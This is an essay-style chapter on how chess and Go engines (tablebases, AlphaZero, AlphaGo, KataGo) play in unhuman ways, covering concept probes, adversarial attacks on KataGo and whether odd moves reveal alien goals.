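Chess has an example of unhuman play that involves no learning or estimates. An *endgame tablebase* lists the result of perfect play for every position with up to a certain number of pieces, currently seven. A program builds it backwards from the checkmates. It marks positions as wins if the player to move can give checkmate, then marks positions as losses if every move leads to a win for the opponent, and repeats the process until it can mark nothing more. The remaining positions are draws.

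A player who follows the table never makes a move that worsens the result, but its play can baffle grandmasters. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, which players considered a routine win. His opponent, a program, defended with a table that Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had computed. Browne failed, studied the ending and tried again. The second time, he needed all fifty moves the rules allowed.

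Researchers now use such exact answers to examine learned engines. *On the Road to Perfection* (2022) compares Leela Chess Zero with tablebases, partly to see how often its moves are correct when it has less time to search. In *Analysing KataGo* (2024), Husna and Müller built a set of Go endgame puzzles labelled with exact scores and optimal moves. A slack move is always an error when judged by exact score, even if the game is still won.

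A player who chose at random among the moves that keep a win could shuffle pieces back and forth indefinitely without getting any closer to mate. So a table also needs a measure of progress, and two are common. *Distance to mate* counts the moves until checkmate. *Distance to zeroing* counts the moves until the next capture or pawn move that keeps the win. The name comes from the fifty-move rule, under which a capture or pawn move resets the count of moves towards a draw to zero.

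The two measures can recommend different moves in a very simple position. Suppose White has a king on g1, rooks on a6 and b1 and a pawn on h2, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's move. If White follows a table that counts moves to mate, White will force mate in two. For instance, White can move the rook from b1 to b7, which keeps the black king off the seventh rank. The king has to move to d8 or f8, and the other rook gives checkmate on a8. With a table that counts moves to the next capture or pawn move, White will push the h-pawn instead, because that resets the count immediately and White is still winning.

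To an onlooker, the pawn move looks as if the program missed a mate in two. It is the chess equivalent of a slack move in Go, but the program cannot be wrong about the result. Its designers chose the measure because of the fifty-move rule, which lets a defender claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Some forced mates with seven pieces take more than 500 moves, and a player who always takes the shortest route to mate may exceed the fifty-move limit along the way.

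Tablebases are strong evidence that a system can have unhuman methods without having an alien goal. A program computes a tablebase from the rules, without any training that could have given the table a goal of its own. Both kinds of table list the position as won, and they differ only in the rule for choosing among winning moves.

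## How unhuman is AlphaZero's chess?

AlphaGo first learned by imitating people, and its search had to override those human habits to choose move 37. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so its play shows where training leads when only the rules and the final result guide it.

### From random moves to superhuman play

AlphaZero does the work of AlphaGo's policy and value networks with a single network. Its two outputs are the move probabilities p and the estimated result v. The network starts with random weights, so at first both outputs are useless. The program then repeats four steps:

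1. It plays a game against itself. Before every move, it runs a tree search guided by the current network.
2. In each position it records π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and uses these shares to choose the move it plays.
3. When the game ends, it records the result z (+1, 0 or −1).
4. It adjusts the network's weights to bring v closer to z and p closer to π in the recorded positions. The next games use the updated network.

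Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), give a formula for the loss, the quantity that the fourth step makes smaller:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. If the network's estimate was 0.2 and the game ended in a win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's distribution of visits. It multiplies each move's share of the visits by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. Suppose the search gave 70% of its visits to one move and 30% to another. If the network gave the two moves 10% and 90%, the term is 1.64. If it gave them 50% each, the term is 0.69. The lowest possible value here is 0.61, which the term reaches when the network's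 probabilities match the visit shares exactly.

In the third term, θ stands for all the network's weights and c is a small constant. The term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

Only the first term contains the result of the game. The second trains the network to match the output of its own search, which is how AlphaZero's play can drift away from human play. When the search finds a good move that the network had given a low probability, training raises that probability, and later searches start from the updated network. After many rounds the program may routinely play moves that few people would consider, although the loss does not reward it for differing from human play.

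*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a later training run in more detail. The search made 800 passes before each move. To keep the games varied, the program added random noise to the network's probabilities and, for the first thirty half-moves, sometimes played a move other than the one the search had visited most.

For the 2018 results, DeepMind trained the chess network for about nine hours, in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, told Scientific American that AlphaZero had shown it could learn chess knowledge automatically, at least with access to 5,000 of those chips (*"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*, 2018).

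### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind reported two main matches against Stockfish 8, the first in the 2017 preprint and the second in the 2018 paper.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
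| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

Critics objected to the playing conditions of the first match. For the 2018 paper, DeepMind gave both sides tournament time limits and added matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a variant with a strong library of opening moves. AlphaZero won those as well. It also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, while examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

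Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero makes up for its slower search by concentrating on the most promising lines, an approach they call arguably more "human-like". According to a chart on DeepMind's website, a grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a conventional engine tens of millions. By that measure AlphaZero is closer to a person than Stockfish 8 was, although it still examines far more moves than any person could.

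### A queen in the corner

One of the ten games that DeepMind released with the preprint shows why people found the style striking. AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a pawn by move 8 to bring its pieces out faster. On moves 21 and 22 it sent a rook to d6 and then f6, deep in Black's half. It later pushed its h-pawn to h6, close to the black king. At move 44 Stockfish captured a second pawn with its queen. AlphaZero attacked the queen with a rook, and Stockfish moved it to h8, the corner next to its own king.

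At move 47 AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight, and two moves later it placed its other rook on f6. After Stockfish's reply, the black king had no legal move. Black's own pieces and pawns filled every neighbouring square except g7, which White's h-pawn controlled. The black queen could leave the corner only by moving to a square where White could capture it.

By the conventional piece values, Stockfish was ahead 25 points to 21. But nine of its points were for a queen that could do almost nothing, and it eventually gave up that queen for a rook and lost. The conventional values describe what pieces are worth on average. AlphaZero's training contained no such values, so nothing in it favored keeping material when giving it up led to better results.

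In *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), David Silver described a similar game. AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth, while Stockfish's evaluation showed Stockfish winning easily. Silver blamed this on the human judgments built into the evaluation, which made it hard for Stockfish to assess positions unlike those its designers had in mind.

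Such games are not a fair sample of AlphaZero's chess. The blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) pointed out that DeepMind had released only ten of the hundred games from the first match, all selected wins. In the longer match, 84% of the games were draws. DeepMind later released 210 chess games, but the best-known accounts of AlphaZero's style still rely mostly on its most spectacular wins.

### Alien, or like Kasparov?

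According to MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero's "Alien" Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI* (2017), Demis Hassabis said at a conference in Long Beach in December 2017 that the program played like neither a human nor a program: "It plays in a third, almost alien, way." His examples were a game in which AlphaZero offered a bishop and a queen for a positional advantage, and another in which it moved its queen into a corner. He was talking about its moves, so even if the word "alien" is apt, it describes AlphaZero's methods and not its goal.

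Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, wrote in an editorial for *Science* that he was pleased to find "a dynamic, open style like my own" in AlphaZero's play. AlphaZero preferred active pieces to extra material, in positions that looked risky to him. He noted that, according to the conventional wisdom, machines would approach perfection through endless dry manoeuvring that usually led to draws.

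In Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), *AlphaZero*, an article on DeepMind's website, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games with Natasha Regan, also likens the games to the secret notebooks of a great player from the past. He says that AlphaZero's pieces "swarm around the opponent's king" and that it keeps them mobile while restricting its opponent's. He finds in its play a "very human sense of consistent purpose". Regan, however, was fascinated by how its analysis differed from that of both top grandmasters and top engines.

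These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the speakers were comparing AlphaZero with different things. Its pawn sacrifices for a lasting attack looked human compared with the play of Stockfish 8, which could play aimlessly when calculation gave no clear answer, but bizarre compared with the principles that chess teachers give their students. Kasparov was also less likely than most players to find this style foreign, because he had played similar attacking chess for decades.

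Another explanation for the style, from Kasparov, is that programs usually reflect the prejudices of their programmers, but AlphaZero taught itself, so its style "reflects the truth". That goes too far, since AlphaZero still lost six games to Stockfish, and a program can also acquire biases by learning from its own games.

### How often does it choose human moves?

We can test impressions of an engine's play by counting how often it chooses the same moves as people. AlphaZero often does in the opening. Silver and colleagues examined the twelve openings that appeared more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero had discovered all twelve during self-play and played each frequently. It agreed with people less in shogi, where it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, from which it departed on the first move.

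For Go, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero compares two networks of the same design, one trained by self-play and the other on human games. The self-play network predicted professionals' moves about half the time. The network trained on human games predicted them somewhat better but played much worse. Go has so many legal moves that agreement half the time means self-play had rediscovered a large part of professional practice.

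In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia, a set of chess networks meant to play like people rather than as well as possible. They trained each network on online games between players of similar strength. Maia predicted the player's move in roughly 46% to 52% of positions, depending on how well the network's level matched the player's. Neither Stockfish nor Leela Chess Zero predicted the player's move in more than about 46% of positions.

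Even a program designed to imitate people therefore misses about half their moves, partly because people differ from one another. An engine's 46% should be compared with roughly 50%, not 100%. The players in this test were also amateurs, and an engine that avoids an amateur's blunder counts as disagreeing with a human, so these scores don't distinguish playing more strangely than people from playing better than they do.

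### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

Two players can choose the same move for different reasons, so McGrath and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero's network for information corresponding to human chess concepts, such as king safety or a threat of checkmate. They defined a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. Many of their concepts came from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8, and they wrote another 116 themselves.

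The researchers fed positions from human games into the network and recorded the activations, the numbers that each of its 20 main layers produces. For each concept and layer, they then trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates the concept's value from a weighted sum of a small number of activations. They tested the probes on new positions and repeated this for versions of the network from different stages of training.

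For concepts with a range of values, they scored a probe by

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For Stockfish 8's overall evaluation of a position, the score rose above 0.75 by the tenth layer once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with greater accuracy in later layers. They began to detect many concepts at around 32,000 steps, about when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly.

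The network did not match human concepts everywhere. The probes detected several pawn concepts poorly or not at all. They could read Stockfish's assessment of material more easily in early layers than in late ones, so AlphaZero may use it as an intermediate step and then discard it or combine it with other information. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from human concepts. Material mattered most early in training, and mobility and king safety became important only later. This fits Sadler's observation that the finished program gives less weight to material than people do.

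The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), emphasises that no part of the objective encouraged humanlike play or activations. AlphaZero presumably learned human concepts because they help predict who will win. If so, some human chess knowledge comes from the game itself, and any strong learner is likely to find it.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The network might contain something that only correlates with the concept in the test positions. An imperfect score is ambiguous too. The quarter of Stockfish's evaluation that the probe missed could reflect unhuman knowledge or only the limits of a simple probe.

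A few of the probe's errors could be explained. McGrath and colleagues examined the twelve positions where the probe most overestimated White's prospects compared with Stockfish's evaluation. In all of them, White could capture the black queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore unfinished exchanges because its search plays them out first, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for them. The disagreement came from how the two programs divide the calculation between search and evaluation, not from a stranger understanding of chess.

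### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes for human concepts cannot find ideas that people have never had, so Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

Researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. In each layer, they measured the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. In a layer that helps to choose moves, the difference was about 3%. The two sets of positions had almost the same rank, at 728 and 730, so the differences in the network were not simply due to AlphaZero's games having more varied positions.

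The extra directions suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, but counting them does not give the number of new concepts. The test also uses AlphaZero's network to describe both sets of games. That network learned from AlphaZero's own games, so the extra directions may only reflect finer distinctions it makes in positions like those it trained on.

To find individual concepts, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had rejected. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfied

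v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose one that relied on as few activations as possible. Such a direction might represent, for example, an increase in the activity of White's pieces.

The researchers next tested whether another program could learn each candidate concept. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in the relevant positions, trained it on some examples of the concept, and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates remained.

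Four of the world's best players, the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each first attempted about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any verbal explanation or label, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

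*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version, gives the scores without linking them to names.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because even if the gains were spread as evenly as these figures allow, it would be about 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error makes it appear.

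The study also had no control group of grandmasters, although the researchers did compare teaching the weaker version of AlphaZero with training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After studying a dozen counterintuitive solutions, a player might simply start looking for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think grandmasters are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

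One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were trying to learn. White could develop a bishop to e3, the natural move and the one the grandmaster chose. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn move to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The detour leaves a weakness in front of the black king, although it appears to waste a move. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and goes on developing pieces. White is better in that line because the black pawn is on h6, and would be lost if it were still on h7.

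Provoking a pawn move like this is an old trick, and players have always sacrificed queens, usually for an immediate gain. The new part was combining the two in a position where few people would look for it. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the analysis, and then solved two of the four later puzzles.

Other ideas were harder to teach. In another puzzle, one grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn move but rejected it because Black could defend an extra pawn with a rook. AlphaZero's analysis allowed that defence because the rook would end up badly placed, but the grandmaster gave more weight to the material.

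### Do AlphaZero and grandmasters want the same result?

Schut and colleagues suggest that some of the differences come from what each player is trying to do. AlphaZero learned against an opponent with the same knowledge and computing power, so it looks for the move that works best against excellent replies. Grandmasters play against other people, so in a drawn position they may choose a slightly worse move that complicates the game, hoping for a mistake. They also get tired and run short of time, so when they are ahead they tend to simplify the position and finish the game quickly. AlphaZero's loss function has no penalty for slow wins, and the program sometimes takes a long strategic route.

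The researchers offer this as a conjecture, and most of it describes different circumstances more than different goals. A grandmaster who complicates a drawn game is also trying to win, but against an opponent who makes mistakes. One who simplifies a winning position is often guarding against the mistakes he might make when tired. If AlphaZero could tire and faced a fallible opponent, the same objective might favour similar choices. The clearest difference in goals is speed, since a person may simply want to go home early.

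When AlphaZero ignores a quick win, its loss function explains the behaviour without any unintended goal, just as AlphaGo's indifference to the margin explained its slack moves. An observer who tried to infer the goal from the play alone might wrongly conclude that AlphaZero was pursuing something other than victory.

### What remains unexplained

The four grandmasters together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying its solutions, and in 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. The researchers had deliberately chosen complex positions and concepts that seemed foreign to human games, so the grandmasters would presumably agree with AlphaZero more often in ordinary positions. This suggests that only a minority of its moves have the strangeness that made it famous, and a few examples were enough to help the grandmasters find some of those.

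The remaining 53% is a poor measure of how much of AlphaZero's chess people cannot learn. It may be too high, because the grandmasters had limited time and only a handful of examples, and they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes before choosing another. But it may also be too low, since the researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidate concepts, mainly because a weaker program could not learn them. Some of those concepts were probably meaningless, or useful in only one position. Others may have been real knowledge that is hard to teach, and there is no way to tell from the study how many.

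A grandmaster who learns to solve these puzzles may still be unable to explain the pattern behind them. Schut and colleagues say it is not clear exactly what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. They could link the concept behind the bishop move to familiar ideas such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, but they had no name or rule for it.

If AlphaZero really steers towards winning, its moves are unhuman enough to count against the claim that every system with unhuman methods has an alien goal. World-class players called some of its ideas "not natural", and its objective depends only on the result of the game. But AlphaZero also rediscovered human openings and many human concepts, and it surprised grandmasters mostly by combining ideas they already knew. It is therefore much weaker evidence about systems whose methods have little in common with human ones.

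## Are the strange moves always good ones?

Some engine moves that look wrong turn out to be sound, as move 37 did, but others are mistakes, and onlookers often cannot tell which is which. Even AlphaGo's makers had this trouble. Hassabis wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), his report on the match against Lee Sedol, that an early move in game 5 looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new one. On another occasion he said AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early in that game.

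### The collapse in game 4

AlphaGo had won the first three games against Lee when it played Black in the fourth on 13 March 2016. Lee collected territory along the edges and in the corners while AlphaGo built up strength at the top and in the centre, which Lee then invaded. By move 76, commentators had begun to think Lee's position was lost. With move 78, he wedged a stone in at L11, between black stones at K11 and M11. The policy network had given this move as low a probability as move 37. AlphaGo answered at K10, which Hassabis later identified as the mistake.

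Hassabis first tweeted that AlphaGo thought it was doing well at move 79 and realised its error only at move 87. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reports his clarification that "thought" and "realisation" meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" on move 87. In between, AlphaGo chose its moves using an estimate that was far too high.

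AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves, from move 87 to move 101, that looked absurd. Move 97, for example, put a stone in the lower left corner, far from the fighting and among five of Lee's stones, and Lee simply answered on the neighbouring point. Lee was ahead by move 92, and An Younggil considered move 105 the final losing move. AlphaGo played well again between moves 131 and 141 but could not catch up. It resigned after move 180, when its estimated chance of winning was below 20%.

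So AlphaGo made its decisive mistake while its estimate was high, and the absurd moves followed once the estimate had fallen and become more accurate. A likely reason is that AlphaGo ignores the margin, which also produced its slack moves. A person who is behind tries to stay close in points and waits for the opponent to slip, but when nearly every move seems to lose, AlphaGo rates a solid one little higher than the others. A crude threat can even score slightly higher in the search, because it works in every line where the opponent fails to answer it. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, called moves 87 to 101 typical mistakes of programs that use this kind of search. But if An was right that AlphaGo could still have saved the game before move 105, those moves wasted real chances of winning, so they were errors even by AlphaGo's own objective.

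Lee's move may not have been sound either. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond was convinced the day after the game that the move didn't work. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a strong amateur withdrew his suggestion that it was a bluff. He thought everyone agreed it was at least the best move available and the one most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong. Both views can be right, since a perfect opponent may be able to refute even the best move in a bad position.

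Aja Huang discussed the error in a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. According to notes in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (2016), his slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. The right answer may have been too deep in the search tree, or the value network may have seen too few similar positions in training. Huang said that the latest version answered move 78 correctly, apparently because DeepMind had simply trained it more. Someone in the audience asked how many more such weaknesses the network had.

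David Silver calls such holes "delusions". He told Communications of the ACM that DeepMind had collected 100 positions in which AlphaGo had them and had tried many remedies. He thought the best was to have the program rely more on trial-and-error learning to correct its own errors, as AlphaZero does. That remedy works for errors that come up when a program plays itself, but Huang's questioner had asked about errors that don't come up in self-play.

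### Deep Blue's move in 1997

In a famous chess story, a world champion took a strange move for genius when it was supposedly a bug. Kasparov had a winning position against IBM's Deep Blue in the first game of their 1997 rematch. On its 44th move, Deep Blue put a rook on d1. Kasparov then pushed a pawn to g7, one step from becoming a queen, and the game was over.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, said on UALR Public Radio (2014) that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched at the last second to a completely different one. An analysis in ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* examines the alternative of a rook check on f5, including one line that runs to move 60. Deep Blue was losing anyway, so the odd move did little harm beyond shortening the game.

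The explanation comes from *The Signal and the Noise*, a 2012 book by the statistician Nate Silver. According to Finley's Wired article about the book, Campbell told Silver that the machine couldn't select a move and picked one at random. Silver argues that Kasparov took the counterintuitive move for a sign of superior intelligence and that it shook his confidence. Boyd (2015) thinks the move clearly affected Kasparov, but that nobody will ever fully understand its effect on his play. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* treats the idea that the bug won Deep Blue the match as speculation, and reports that IBM fixed the bug before the second game.

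Some retellings also seem to mix up two moves. Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising a move for "defending while ahead", which cannot describe game 1, because Deep Blue was losing it. The comment fits the second game better, and ChessBase links Kasparov's suspicions to Deep Blue's 36th move in that game. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes Kasparov as seeing "a very human sense of danger" when the machine passed up a decisive short-term advantage. It had no such advantage at the end of game 1, so the move people admired was probably not the random one. The claim that Kasparov also saw depth in the random move rests mainly on Silver's account.

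If Campbell is right, the rook move is not evidence about Deep Blue's goal, because the program did not use its evaluation of the position to make the final choice.

### An opponent trained to find the holes

Lee had to find AlphaGo's weakness himself, during play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the *adversary*, to look for weaknesses in KataGo. The adversary began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. An engine's search normally uses the engine's own network to predict the opponent's replies. The adversary's search used KataGo's policy network instead, so it could look for moves that KataGo would answer badly. It could query that network but not read its weights. The researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later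 ones, and finally against versions that searched more.

The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large, ring-shaped group of stones. It then fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole group, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. The adversary's own estimates are less confident and change more slowly.

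| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary's win rate at that setting was measured over only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even losing 58% of games would be a very poor result for a superhuman engine, because this adversary loses to amateurs. Its training used 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo, and it learned little about Go beyond how to beat KataGo.

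The adversary also pursues an intended goal by an unhuman method. Its makers rewarded it for beating KataGo, and it does so with moves a club player would be embarrassed to make, so whether these strange moves are good depends on the opponent.

A person can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each made 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten several engines the same way, including SAI, the one that learns how points relate to winning.

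The adversary did worse against engines it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman engine. The adversary is a weak player, so even these wins are remarkable. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Timbers and colleagues, whose trained attacker won 65% of its Go games against a copy of AlphaZero that made 800 visits per move.

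The researchers found signs of the problem inside KataGo's network by comparing its activations on two positions that differed only in whether a single stone closed the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of them differed sharply in layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same groups in a similar way.

### Losing by passing

Wang and colleagues had earlier found a simpler attack. Their adversary was trained with only 0.13% of KataGo's training budget and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It claims one corner and leaves scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo surrounds. KataGo then passes, as if the game were finished, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game with the adversary ahead on points.

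Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting, and KataGo would have won easily. The Tromp-Taylor rules leave such stones on the board, so the area around them counts for nobody. (The version in these games does remove stones trapped inside groups that would survive even if their owner passed every turn, but KataGo had not made its groups that safe.)

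KataGo's defeat was real, although the blunder is much less shocking than the loss of a huge group. Wang and colleagues reject the objection that KataGo was playing sensibly by human rules and lost on a technicality. They had switched off its optional settings for human-style scoring. The network receives the rule set as part of its input, and it had trained under the rules used here at least as often as under any other set. Wu estimated their share of the training data at a few percent, or perhaps 10% to 20% if one includes rule sets that differ only in details irrelevant to this attack.

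The attack also becomes much weaker when KataGo searches. Against KataGo with eight visits, the adversary won 15% of games with its usual search. To win 88%, it had to simulate KataGo's whole search at every step. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until its remaining moves could not matter, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They found the ring attack by training against KataGo with that rule.

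### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the engine's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though that network made only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

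Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new adversaries against each repaired engine.

| Engine under attack | New attack | Engine's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
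| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Engine with a different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The first three rows concern KataGo's official training, which by then included more ring positions, some contributed by players who had found new versions online. In the "gift", a different kind of blunder, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prohibits the recapture. KataGo's network receives a marker for moves this rule forbids, and the exchange would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

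For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues had an attacker and KataGo take turns learning to beat each other. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every attacker it had trained against, as long as it searched a little. It still lost to new attackers, although the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

The third defence tested a suggestion from KataGo's developer about the engine's convolutional network. Such a network processes the board by building up from small neighbourhoods, so it may learn a local procedure for deciding whether a group is safe, and that procedure may fail on a large ring. The researchers therefore built an engine around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but with twice as many visits it still lost 78% of its games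 to a ring attack. Even the original adversary, which had never played this engine, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

That result makes the convolutional network unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may never explore the positions it misjudges. People find the new rings much like the old ones and just as easy to defend against. AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts on its own, but these Go engines seem to lack a concept that amateurs learn easily.

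None of the defences stopped the attacks, but they increased the compute the attacks needed. Training against a *known* attack took little compute, so Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks faster to give the engine a much wider variety to learn from. They also suggest training methods that use many different opponents, and engines that keep learning while under attack.

### A failure of skill or of goal?

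In all these Go games, the rules for scoring a finished game stayed exactly as the designers had written them. The error was in the learned estimate of how an unfinished game would end. On this account, AlphaGo's and KataGo's blunders were failures of skill, and so are further examples of unhuman play by systems with an intended goal. This weakens both forms of the inference from strange methods to alien goals.

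The results for different numbers of visits support this reading. Suppose that KataGo can either defend its ring or play elsewhere, with these invented figures:

| Move | True chance of winning | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the ring | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Play elsewhere | 0.02 | 0.99 |

A player that relied on the estimate alone would play elsewhere and lose the ring. A search also evaluates later positions in that line. Each pass that reaches the capture returns a value near 0, since even KataGo's network rates the position as lost once the ring has been captured. If a fraction f of the passes gets that far, the average value of playing elsewhere is 0.99 × (1 − f). When f exceeds about 2%, this average drops below the 0.97 for defending, and the search starts to favour defending.

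If KataGo's estimate is wrong, more search should therefore make it lose less often, and it does. If KataGo had been aiming at some result other than winning, more search should have made it better at reaching that result. Passing is an even clearer case, because two passes end the game and the search then uses the exact score instead of an estimate. A ring's capture may be many moves ahead, and a search that stops before then must rely on the faulty estimate. This may be why even ten million visits were often not enough.

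A serious objection is that "mistaken about winning" and "pursuing something else" describe the same behaviour. Without search, KataGo chooses moves using what its network has learned, and in ring positions this leads it to lose. A flawless player whose goal was to reach positions that the network rates highly, whether or not they win, could make the same moves there. Someone who saw only those positions would have no reason to say that KataGo was trying to win.

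The reply is right about the behaviour in those positions, but the same reasoning would imply that a pupil who believes 7 × 8 is 54 has the goal of writing 54. KataGo's estimate is a prediction of who will win, so the end of the game can prove it false, and KataGo chooses different moves when its search finds the danger in time. The adversary also has to lure KataGo into the rings, whereas some other trained agents competently pursue the wrong result on their own when their surroundings change.

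A program that always picks the move with the highest estimate tends to favour positions it overrates, so it could in principle steer towards its own errors. Self-play corrects many of these errors, because the program reaches the overrated positions, loses, and learns from the result. The remaining errors are mostly in positions that self-play rarely reaches, and it takes an opponent like Lee or a trained adversary to expose them.

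## Can a player's goal be read from its moves?

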